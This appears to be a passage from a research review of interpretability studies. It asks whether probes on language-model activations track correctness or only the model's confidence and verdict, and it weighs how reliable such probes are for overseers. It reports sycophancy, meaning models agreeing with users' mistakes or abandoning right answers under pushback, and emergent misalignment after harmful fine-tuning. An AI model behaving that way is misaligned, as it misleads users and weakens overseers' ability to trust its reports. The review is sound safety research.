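The readings from before the answer serve as a control. Most of the signal appeared only after the model had answered. If the decision depended mainly on the question, for example on how obscure its subject is, the decision probe should have done nearly as well on the earlier readings.

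Some gap between the two probes is expected, because the model makes the later decision itself, from much the same text, whereas correctness depends on facts it may not have learned. Lucky guesses also add noise to the correctness labels, since the questions had four options. Suppose a model with 60% accuracy either has learned the answer to a question or guesses at random. It has then learned 47% of the answers and guesses another 13% correctly. A probe that perfectly distinguished learned answers from guesses would still reach an AUROC of 0.89, so lucky guesses alone can't explain a score of 0.66. Confident mistakes probably account for much of the rest.

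Gemma 3 27B showed the same pattern. At the layer where the decision was easiest to predict, the decision explained about 58% of the variation in the decision probe's scores, while correctness explained about 3% of the variation in the correctness probe's scores. In both models, the two directions were nearly at right angles, though that is weak evidence on its own (see earlier sections).

Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 along the part of the stated-confidence direction that does not overlap with the token-probability direction. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while steering towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model already abstained only about 15% of the time. Kumaran did not repeat this test on Gemma 3, where the two directions were too similar to separate (cosine about 0.80). The degree of overlap evidently varies between models.

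### The model's verdict on its own answer

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions. They then showed the model each of its answers, asked whether it was correct, and asked for a second answer. The model said that 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones were correct.

A probe at the line break after the answer predicted the model's yes-or-no verdict on that answer with an AUROC of 0.986, even though the request to check the answer came later in the prompt. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no", 0.60 with stated confidence and 0.46 with correctness. Among wrong answers alone, the score's correlation with the verdict was still 0.83.

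Given these endorsement rates, a probe for the model's verdict could easily be mistaken for a correctness probe. If the probe's score records only whether the model endorses an answer, its AUROC for correctness is (1 + a − b)/2, where a is the share of right answers the model endorses and b is the share of wrong ones. This gives 0.65 for Gemma 3 and 0.72 for Qwen2.5-7B, which endorsed 95% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. A score that also reflected the strength of the verdict would probably do better, and many of the correctness probes in earlier sections did not score much higher than these two values.

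The verdict probe also carried over between tasks, but much better from language inference to trivia than the other way. Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment on language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A verdict probe trained on language inference scored 0.934 on trivia. One trained on trivia scored only 0.587 on language inference, where the probe trained on that task scored 0.868. They suggest that the language-inference probe found a general feature and the trivia probe a more specific one, which would fit the earlier two-domain example. Since the language-inference direction works well on both tasks, the tasks do at least share a direction for the verdict.

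Kumaran and colleagues also trained a different probe on wrong answers that the model went on to change, to predict whether the second answer would be right. The model's stated confidence and the strength of its verdict both predicted this at close to chance. The probe scored 0.614 on trivia and 0.862 on language inference, so the activations held some information about the right answer that the model's verdict did not reflect. But the probe did not transfer between tasks. It scored 0.477 when trained on language inference and tested on trivia, and 0.547 the other way. In this study, the signal that generalized across tasks was the model's opinion of its answer, while the information about whether it could find the right one was specific to the task.

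Two causal tests of the verdict signal gave different results. When Kumaran and colleagues overwrote the answer in the prompt, Gemma could no longer distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original activation at the line break alone recovered about 74% of that ability. But removing this activation from an intact prompt did not reduce it, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

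### A direction for stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared a direction for accuracy with one for stated confidence in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They found the accuracy direction by prompting the model only to solve each problem and predicting how often it would be right over repeated attempts. They found the confidence direction by prompting it only to rate its chances of being right. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the two directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that models contain good information about their own accuracy but don't use it when they state their confidence.

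The low cosine doesn't establish this, partly because the two probes were trained on activations from different prompts. Difference-of-means directions also gave different cosines, which reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating and fell to −0.63 when it asked for both a rating and a solution. Miao and Ungar attribute the reversal to reasoning, which they think disrupts the model's self-assessment. But their printed prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has done any reasoning. The wording of the request alone may cause the reversal.

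Miao and Ungar also steered stated confidence towards the accuracy probe's estimate for each question. On competition maths problems, this cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 15–36 percentage points to 3–11. The probe's estimate is useful, but an overseer with access to the activations could read it directly, without changing the model's stated confidence.

The confidence direction seems to be fairly general. A direction that Miao and Ungar built from maths problems alone also raised and lowered stated confidence on trivia and exam questions, although the effect was small in Qwen. Cheng and colleagues built confidence directions from five datasets covering maths, science and general knowledge. Within each of three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, these directions had cosines of at least 0.85 with one another, whereas most of the correctness directions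 that Azizian and colleagues compared had cosines below 0.5. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because Cheng and colleagues always took the activation at the end of the same sentence, "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is".

Adding this confidence direction also made the models less likely to go back on an answer they had just proposed, much as the value axis did. The confidence direction worked about as well here as a commitment direction, which Cheng and colleagues built by subtracting activations at provisional answers from those at final ones. The commitment direction had little effect on stated confidence, and it may act mainly on the choice of the next word, since its negative end promotes words such as "But" and "However". Neither direction makes answers more accurate. Steering towards confidence from the start of each problem shortened the responses by 8% to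 20% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points.

### When an answer persists or an earlier step is wrong

*Not One Belief* trains a correctness probe on a model's first answers to trivia questions, then applies the same probe after the user asks again, agrees or proposes a different answer. When Qwen2.5-7B kept a wrong answer after the user asked again, the probe's score (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose by an average of 0.32 on questions left out of its training. The score also rose when the model switched to a right answer supplied by the user, and fell when the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

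After the user argued for a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC for correctness fell from 0.848 to 0.649. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.852 before the argument and 0.862 after it. The paper concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model keeps, whether or not it is true.

The evidence for this is limited. On held-out questions, the pattern was clear only in Qwen2.5-7B, with some support from Llama-3-8B. In Mistral and Phi-4, the scores of persistent wrong answers fell. Some of the rise could come from the probe becoming less reliable after the first turn. Wrong answers start with low scores, so a probe that drifted towards giving every answer the same score would raise them. Even then, the unreliability would be a problem for an overseer who fitted the probe on first answers and used it on whole conversations.

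Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether a linear probe could detect mistakes in earlier steps of a calculation. They gave small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced an earlier result with a wrong one, for example by adding one or multiplying by ten. The probe detected these errors with an AUROC above 0.98, and it detected each type of error it had not seen in training with an AUROC above 0.91.

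The models hardly ever expressed doubt about these errors. When Goel and colleagues asked them for a confidence score, their answers clustered at two extreme values, and the error rate was about the same at both. Yet the probe's score did not predict which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53).

Goel and colleagues describe this as the model knowing about the error without saying so. The detection result is strong, and the probe's failure to predict final answers has two plausible explanations. The probe had learned to separate faulty working from clean working, and every case in the second test contained a planted error, so the scores may all have been high. The models also solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even without planted errors, so there were few right answers for an error to spoil. A probe trained directly to predict wrong final answers might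 have done better. Still, an overseer could not use this probe's score to tell which errors mattered.

### A test that separates confidence from correctness

A correctness probe that works may be detecting how familiar the question is, the model's assessment of its answer, or further evidence about whether the answer is right. The usual test compares all right answers with all wrong ones. Models are committed to most of their right answers, so a probe for commitment also passes this test.

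A better test would compare right answers that the model withdraws with wrong answers that it keeps. A correctness probe should score the withdrawn right answers higher, giving an AUROC above 0.5, while a commitment probe should score the kept wrong answers higher, giving an AUROC below 0.5. Ideally, both answers would be to the same question, as in Kirin's paired comparison, and would have similar token probabilities.

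The same idea could improve the probe's training. If half of the answers the model keeps and half of those it withdraws were correct in the training data, the model's decision would no longer help predict the label. The probe could then succeed only by using some other sign of correctness.

Two results from earlier sections come close to this test. Cho and colleagues studied popular misconceptions, and Han and colleagues studied answers given with similar confidence. Both results suggest that activations contain some information about correctness beyond the model's confidence.

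A probe cannot detect an error if nothing in the activations distinguishes it from a right answer. Subhnil and colleagues trained what they call a confidence probe on right and wrong solutions to maths problems. It detected near misses more often than it detected failures that they attribute to gaps in the model's capability.

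## Whether "good" and "true" share one axis

The verdict probe in the previous section predicted whether a model would endorse its own answer. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) makes a much broader claim, that models use one axis to endorse facts, support policies and tell good words from bad. Its experiments show that a model's verdicts on very different subjects have a common component. It is less clear that goodness and truth themselves share an axis, and a 2026 experiment with other kinds of goodness found overlapping but distinct directions.

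### An axis built from opinions

Lu and colleagues began with 175 statements on contested topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." Their main model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, had to reply "A" if it supported the statement or "B" if it opposed it. In a second version, it gave a rating from 0 to 9. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer.

Lu and colleagues then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the first principal component is the w of length one that maximises wᵀΣw, the variance of the activations along w. PCA uses no labels, so they chose 134 statements of which the model supported about half, which made the model's stance a large source of variation. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*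 (2021) had used PCA to find a "moral direction" in BERT, an older language model, from questions about everyday actions.

At layer 28 of 48, the first component accounted for 26.3% of the variation in activations. Scores along it correlated with the model's decision at 0.892, and no other component's correlation reached 0.3. Lu and colleagues chose this layer because the axes from the letter and rating versions were most similar there (0.761).

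Lu and colleagues next built two comparison axes in the same way. For valence, meaning how positive or negative a word is, the model classified words such as "gain" and "loss". For truth, it answered "right" or "wrong" to 100 statements about the order of two letters, such as "a" comes before "b". They scored the activations from each task on both that task's new axis and the original one. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.964 for the words, 0.995 for the letters, and 0.988 in a test with simple sums. They named their discovery the valence-assent axis, where assent is the model's readiness to endorse a claim.

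### Steering verdicts and reasons

Adding the axis to the activations made the model more supportive of the contested statements, and subtracting it made the model more opposed. Lu and colleagues' choice of steering strengths partly guaranteed this effect, because they used only the range over which average support rose steadily. That choice did not guarantee steering's effects on other tasks, such as making the model judge news headlines as more positive or more negative.

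The controls rule out some simple explanations. The main task used the letters "M" and "N", so the axis does not just favour "A" over "B". It also does not just favour whichever option comes first, because steering worked both in these two-way prompts, where the favourable reply came first, and on the rating scale, which starts at the unfavourable end. In another task, the model chose between two words after a row of Xs, with word order balanced across trials. Steering changed its choice between words like "correct" and "incorrect" but had no detectable effect on neutral pairs like "banana" and "apple".

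This last result suggests that the axis may partly work by making positive words more likely, which would favour "right" over "wrong" and "yes" over "no" whatever the question. That can't be the whole explanation, because steering also changed answers that consisted of letters and numbers.

To see whether the axis affects reasoning, Lu and colleagues asked the model to explain its thinking before it answered. They tested it on the alphabetical order of two words and on 30 yes-or-no questions from TruthfulQA. When they steered against the truth, the model often produced what they call a coherent hallucination, a false argument that fitted its false answer. For example, when asked whether toads are frogs, it stressed their differences if steered towards "no" and their shared classification if steered towards "yes".

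Lu and colleagues estimate that full-strength steering against the truth multiplied the odds of a coherent hallucination, relative to sound reasoning, by about 11 in the alphabetical task and 19 on the factual questions. They conclude that the model builds a rationale to suit the axis. However, the odds of an argument that contradicted the model's own answer rose almost as steeply, by factors of about 8 and 15. In one printed example, steering changed the model's verdict but not its reasons. The model correctly works out that "house" comes before "ice", then agrees that "ice" comes first.

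The model also wrote open-ended evaluations of 30 debatable or false claims, such as that aliens have visited Earth. Steering moved both its arguments and its conclusions, but moved the conclusions more. Another language model still rated 66.7% of the responses as soundly reasoned under full-strength steering towards opposing the claims, and 36.7% under full-strength steering towards supporting them. The gap is probably partly because the list includes conspiracy theories, which are hard to defend soundly.

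### Similar scores from different directions

Lu and colleagues repeated the main tests on eight instruction-tuned models: five sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The steering effects appeared in all of them, although only four were accurate enough without steering to be included in the alphabetical reasoning test.

The correlations of 0.964 and 0.995 are between scores, which can correlate strongly even when the directions are nearly perpendicular, as with the truth probes that Ying and colleagues compared. Suppose the stimuli fall into two equal groups and are scored along two perpendicular directions. Along both directions, the first group's scores average +5 and the second group's average −5, with independent noise of variance one. The covariance of the two scores is 25 and the variance of each is 26, so their correlation is 25/26, or about 0.96, even though the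 cosine between the directions is zero.

The paper's supplement compares the vectors directly, using a correlation between their entries that is nearly the same as a cosine. In Qwen2.5-14B, the similarity to the original axis was 0.556 for valence and 0.640 for truth. Squaring 0.640 gives about 0.41, so the truth axis and the original axis share about 41% of their squared length. That is far more than two random directions would share, but most of each axis is still not shared with the other.

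The axes from the two versions of the opinion task had a similarity of only 0.761, even though both versions used the same statements. Against that ceiling, 0.640 for a completely different subject is impressive, which supports Lu and colleagues.

The table gives all eight models' results on the letter-order task. The last three columns show how well scores predicted the model's own answers, how well they predicted the facts, and how often the model was right.

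| Model | Correlation of scores | Similarity of vectors | AUROC for own answers | AUROC for the facts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.999 | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.719 | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.947 | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.887 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.660 | 0.986 | 0.916 | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.741 | 0.382 | 0.969 | 0.748 | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.950 | 0.511 | 1.000 | 0.706 | 51% |
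| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.995 | 0.640 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.994 | 0.526 | 0.978 | 0.961 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.988 | 0.606 | 0.938 | 0.999 | 78% |

In the smaller models, the scores followed the model's own answers much more closely than the facts. Lu and colleagues say that the axis primarily reflects internal confidence, not correctness. The main model was right 92% of the time, so its results could hardly distinguish confidence from correctness.

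Mistral's accuracy was close to chance, but its scores still ranked true statements above false ones fairly well. This would happen if the model gave the same reply to nearly every statement but favored "right" more strongly for the true ones. The largest model is an exception to the pattern because its scores separated true from false statements almost perfectly but predicted its own answers less well. In that model, the axis represented something closer to truth than to the model's final answer.

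### A verdict on its way out

Lu and colleagues took all three axes from activations at the last token of a prompt that allows only two replies. At that point the model mainly has to choose a reply, so the activations probably differ most according to which reply it will give. The common component could therefore be a general "yes" or "no" to whatever the prompt asks. That would still be interesting, because the replies were different words and letters, but it would not mean that the model has one representation for goodness and truth.

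None of the tasks that produced the axes tests cases where "good" and "true" conflict. The contested statements have no agreed truth value, single words are neither true nor false, and the order of two letters is neither good nor bad. The two can conflict in a true report that an earthquake killed thousands of people, or in a false report that nobody died. It would be hard to represent such sentences on a single scale. Two separate scales that both contribute to a common verdict signal could represent them easily, and could also produce all the correlations that Lu and colleagues found.

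Another useful test would be to reverse the question and ask the model whether a statement about letters is false. A verdict axis should then reverse its ordering of true and false statements, while a truth axis should not. Jiang and colleagues used a reversed question to check their value axis, but the prompts of Lu and colleagues always pair the favourable reply with the favourable judgement.

Lu and colleagues describe the axis as a signal for assent more than a general regulator of factual answers. They predict that it has little influence when the model simply works out 3 + 8, because that requires no stance, but they did not test this. If the prediction holds, the axis cannot be a general correctness direction, because recalling a birth year or solving a word problem does not require a stance either. They also leave open whether the axis exists in base models and whether it affects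 long mathematical reasoning.

The axis could still matter a good deal where people use models as judges. It might also help explain why separately fitted truth probes respond to things other than truth, and it may be related to models agreeing with a user's opinion, which the next section covers.

### Goodness of three kinds

Researchers can test whether a model confuses two kinds of goodness by varying them independently. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) did this for moral, grammatical and economic value in *Value Entanglement*. They did not include factual truth, though grammaticality is at least a kind of correctness.

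They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd. They made one set of 68 sentences by writing four versions of each, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. They made the other set by adding an irrelevant object at four price levels. For example, the kidney donor might notice a $25 Casio watch or a far more expensive Patek Philippe on the nurse's wrist. People rated the first set for morality and grammar, and the correlation between the two ratings was only 0.05.

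Many models confused grammatical correctness with moral goodness. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B rated the grammar of an error-free sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77, while people rated it at 8.22. The model gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water, although the sentence as printed contains a small error.

The table shows how strongly some models' ratings of grammar and price correlated with morality, which should not have affected them, and with the right standard. The standard is people's ratings for grammar and the logarithm of the retail price for price.

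| Model | Grammar: morality | Grammar: right standard | Price: morality | Price: right standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
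| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

The confusion rarely went the other way. The tested models' moral ratings had a correlation of at least 0.91 with people's moral ratings and almost none with grammar or price.

Two small closed models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, kept morality separate from grammar but not from price. Gemma 3 27B showed nearly the reverse pattern. If one axis produced all three ratings, a model that didn't separate morality from price shouldn't separate it from grammar either, so these results are good evidence against a single axis.

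The largest closed models and some open ones, such as GPT-OSS-20B, showed neither effect. Parameter count did not predict the confusion. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the grammar effect in all 11 affected models and the price effect in 15 of 19. So the confusion seems to affect quick ratings more than reasoned judgements, which might be why models that normally reason before answering avoid it, if they do.

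#### Moral or merely pleasant

Good deeds are usually pleasant to read about, so a general signal for pleasantness might explain the results. To test this, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya wrote matching sentences that were morally neutral but varied in pleasantness, with subjects such as the first warm day after winter and a dead rat behind a cupboard. In the 11 models whose grammar ratings had correlated with morality, the average correlation was 0.37 for morality but only 0.18 for pleasantness.

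Pleasantness had a significant effect on price ratings in 8 of 19 models, and in Qwen2.5-7B its effect was stronger than that of morality (0.85 compared with 0.73). Valence contributes to the price ratings of some models but explains the grammar ratings poorly, which is hard to reconcile with one general scale from bad to good. However, a warm day is much milder than saving a life, and this difference in intensity may explain some of the gap between the effects of pleasantness and morality.

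The correlation in Qwen2.5-7B remained at 0.40 when the sentences at each grammar level were about equally probable. This suggests that the confusion doesn't arise only because harmful acts and bad grammar might both be rare in the training text.

### Directions that overlap

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya then looked for the same confusion inside the models. Their moral direction was the difference of means between 48 virtuous and 48 harmful actions, and they built directions for grammar and price in the same way. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, the sentences' moral and grammar scores correlated at 0.75, even though the sentences varied morality and grammar independently. None of the directions predicted unrelated scales such as animal size, so the overlap did not extend to every scale that runs from low to high.

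In the same model, the correlation between the moral and price scores was 0.37 at layer 9 but −0.80 at layer 17, where descriptions of good deeds scored as cheaper. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Small-24B also had negative correlations in their middle layers. One shared axis could not produce this reversal, but separate directions could if the angle between them changed from layer to layer.

Base models showed overlap too, so pretraining alone can produce it. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya suggest that the representations overlap because the word "good" has many uses, and that post-training may reinforce this by rewarding different kinds of good output alike. In two of the three models they compared, the size of the overlap differed significantly between the base and instruction-tuned versions.

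#### Flipping the moral direction

To find out whether the moral direction was interfering with the other ratings, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya changed it while the model worked. Ordinary ablation did not have a reliable effect even on moral ratings, so they subtracted the component twice:

h′ = h − 2(v·h)v.

Despite its name, this "double ablation" reverses the moral score instead of removing it. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. It also made the model's price and grammar ratings more accurate. The correlation between price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. The two other models tested gave similar results.

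This is causal evidence that moral information interferes with judgements of price and grammar, but how it does so is less clear. Suppose the price rating is p + bm, where p depends on price, m depends on morality, and the two are uncorrelated. Reversing m gives p − bm, which correlates with the real price as well as before. The improvement therefore suggests that the reversal, made at one layer at a time, cancelled moral information that reached the answer by other routes. This would also fit the weak effect of ordinary ablation.

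#### Why the leakage runs one way

If morality and grammar were the same direction, a grammatical error would lower a sentence's moral score just as a cruel act would lower its grammar score. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya are not sure why the effect was so lopsided, but suggest that training may emphasise moral judgement more than grammar. Simple geometry may also explain it.

Suppose that changing a wicked act to a virtuous one moves the activation three units along a moral direction, that correcting the grammar moves it one unit along a grammar direction, and that the cosine between the two directions is 0.3. The moral change then raises the grammar score by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, almost as much as correcting the grammar does. Correcting the grammar raises the moral score by only 0.3, a tenth as much as the moral change does. Morality can therefore severely confound the grammar score while grammar barely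 affects the moral score, even though the two directions are fairly distinct.

A stronger feature, such as whether the text describes something harmful, could likewise dominate a correctness probe's scores even if the probe overlaps with it only modestly. An overseer would not notice this on test data where right and wrong answers were equally harmless.

Even moral value alone may not be a single direction. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, fitted a separate probe for each of six moral concerns, including care, fairness and loyalty, in small OLMo models. The average cosine between the six directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the moral directions were related but far from identical. Each probe separated moral sentences from neutral ones, so what the directions share may only reflect that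 a sentence concerns morality or is emotionally charged. Each probe was also trained on only 32 pairs of sentences.

### A shared direction behind broad misbehaviour

Other research also suggests that models link several kinds of badness. A model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, sometimes begins to misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied its internal basis in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) report that Soligo and colleagues found similar directions in separately trained models and used them to suppress misbehaviour across models.

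Haseeb and Tahir asked whether such models also share internal components. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. On questions outside these subjects, the copies gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time. For each copy, they ranked the attention heads by how far each head moved activations along a misalignment direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three copies.

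They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained coherent, so the replacement did not simply break the models. Transplanting the outputs of the three shared heads from one copy to another preserved 59% to 119% of those heads' original effect on which answers the model favoured. But the replacement experiment used only nine prompts. Haseeb and Tahir also computed all three directions from answers written by the medical copy, which could make the copies look more alike than they are.

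Cho, Li and Leshinskaya suspect that emergent misalignment and value entanglement have the same cause. They propose that harmful training moves or reverses one or more value directions that already overlap, so the model becomes worse in several ways at once. They say they plan to test this conjecture. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives it some indirect support. In that study, a model's activations before the harmful training predicted how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Training also shifted activations in similar ways on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts.

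Other evidence weakens any account based on one stable direction. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment seemed easy to reverse largely because the training answers differed in length, and that current analyses give only limited evidence of stable internal signatures. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls it an open question why models generalise this broadly.

Even if the conjecture is right, it would not establish that "good" and "true" share an axis. Harmful medical advice is usually also false, so training a model on it exposes the model to both harm and falsehood. A better experiment would train one model on advice that is false but harmless and another on advice that is accurate but malicious, then compare how each changes the model's moral and truth directions.

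## Agreeing with the user compared with telling the truth

Models sometimes agree with users who are wrong. If a model had one general feature for good answers, and training had taught it that pleasing answers are good, the feature might be stronger for an agreeable mistake than for an honest correction. Most of the evidence suggests that models represent agreement, truth and praise separately. Researchers still disagree about how much internal processing agreement and truth share, partly because they use "sycophancy direction" to mean several different things.

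### Varying the user's claim and the truth independently

Suppose researchers collect some conversations in which a model agrees with a user's mistake and others in which it corrects the mistake, then fit a direction to separate them. The direction may have nothing to do with sycophancy. It could respond to any agreement, including agreement with a user who is right, or to any false statement, including an honest mistake by the model. To tell these apart, a study has to vary the user's claim and the truth independently. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, give the resulting four cases these names:

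| | The model's answer is right | The model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| It disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

The model also has to know the right answer, because otherwise it may agree with a false claim out of ignorance. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no view. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses a similar filter and varies the wording. In one of its ten formats, the user says that a certain value is not the answer, so agreeing is wrong when that value is correct. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used genuine agreements as 29% of the negative examples for their sycophancy probe. A probe that only recognised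 agreement would get those examples wrong.

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) steered Llama-3-8B along a difference-of-means direction from agreement to disagreement, to make it less sycophantic. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, such as whether cats are better than dogs, agreement fell by 89%. But agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 14%. With a neutral prompt instead of a chatty one, half the steering strength lowered agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%. A test with only false statements would have missed this side effect, because the model rarely agreed with them even before steering.

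Buchan also found that the activations for sycophantic and factual agreement varied along mostly different directions. This is only weak evidence that the model represents deference and conviction differently. The sycophantic examples were mostly preferences about things like pets and drinks, and the others were mostly facts, so the directions may differ because of the subject matter.

### Two kinds of agreement, and praise

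Vennemeyer and colleagues used nine datasets of simple facts and sums. In one example, the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model replies, "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5." The researchers recorded the activation at the end of each reply. For each behaviour, they then calculated the difference between the mean activation for replies that showed it and the mean for all other replies.

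In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity began to fall around layer 10, reached 0.07 by layer 25, and partly recovered from layer 30. The direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both at every layer. Four other models showed the same pattern.

Steering also affected the behaviours separately. Adding the sycophantic-agreement direction to Qwen3-30B changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and changed the other two by about one point. The separation was less clean for praise in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering changed praise by 38.8 points and the other two behaviours by 7.9. On a harder set of questions about popular misconceptions, with no check that the model knew the answers, steering still changed sycophantic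 agreement 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour.

These results show that a model does not treat all agreement alike, but they don't require a special feature for sycophancy. Suppose that the activation at the end of a reply is

h ≈ μ + σa + τt,

where μ is an average activation, σ is +1 if the reply agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees, and τ is +1 if the reply is true and −1 if it is false. The vectors a and t are directions for agreement and truth, at right angles to each other. If the four cases in the table are equally common, the method gives a direction proportional to a − t for sycophantic agreement and one proportional to a + t for genuine agreement. The cosine between them is

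(|a|² − |t|²) / (|a|² + |t|²).

This cosine is close to 1 when the truth signal is weak, as it may well be in early layers, and 0 when the two signals are equally strong. A cosine of 0.07 means t is about 93% as long as a.

The same two-signal explanation also predicts that steering will be selective. Adding a − t pushes the language model towards agreement and away from truth. When the user is wrong, both pushes make it more likely to repeat the mistake. When the user is right, the pushes oppose each other, so genuine agreement hardly changes. Separate signals for agreement and truth could therefore produce all of the main results about agreement.

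Vennemeyer and colleagues do not settle how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty. Ying and colleagues tested ordinary truth probes on chat models and found that they could barely separate sycophantic from genuine agreement. This is evidence against t being the ordinary truth direction, at least on the harder multiple-choice questions they used.

The separation of praise is less surprising. Vennemeyer and colleagues added the praise to the replies, so a direction that tracks flattering words would be enough to separate it. But they varied the phrasing and included look-alikes such as "perfectly adequate", which rules out the simplest kind of word matching.

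### Steering for truth under pushback

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied what happens when a user doubts an answer without proposing another. The model answers a question, the user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model answers again. On TruthfulQA, Gemma-3-4B changed 41% of its correct first answers to wrong ones, and Llama-3.2-3B changed 52%.

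Genadi and colleagues fitted a probe to the output of each attention head and steered the heads whose probes were most accurate. This cut the rates to 34% and 25%. Steering the residual stream reduced the rate much less in Llama and did not reduce it in Gemma, even though a probe on Gemma's residual stream was 99.6% accurate. That accuracy may be misleading, because the examples apparently include the second reply, which often opens with an apology when the model gives in.

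They also steered Gemma along a "truthful" direction from earlier work. Its first and second answers both became more accurate, but it gave up right answers as often as before. Its second answers could still improve because it had more right first answers to keep. Steering along the sycophancy direction made the model give in less often, with little loss of accuracy. The two directions had an average cosine of −0.22 within individual heads, and about a third of the 32 most important heads were the same for both.

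Genadi and colleagues conclude that factual accuracy and resistance to deference come from related but distinct mechanisms. The steering result supports this better than the cosine does, but that result applies only to this kind of pushback. A user who asks "are you sure?" has not made a claim that the model could classify as false, so a truth direction may have little effect.

### The case for a shared mechanism

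In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that models detect a user's error with the same attention heads they use to judge any statement, but agree with the user anyway. Pandey tested twelve open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two kinds of prompt. In one, the user suggests a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" In the other, the model must say whether a statement is true or false.

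For each kind of prompt, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output at the end of the prompt differed between right and wrong answers. Each list's length was the square root of the model's number of heads, so two unrelated lists would share about one head. The actual lists shared between 40% and 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%. In Gemma-2-2B they shared 13 of 15. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with one that didn't involve judging correctness, the overlap fell to 5 of 15.

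The shared heads also wrote in fairly similar directions. The average cosine between a head's outputs for the two tasks was 0.43 to 0.81, depending on the model, though some individual heads had negative cosines. The two tasks' directions for the whole residual stream had cosines of 0.44 to 0.73. In Llama-3.1-8B the cosine was 0.44, only slightly more than the 0.38 Pandey got from shuffled data.

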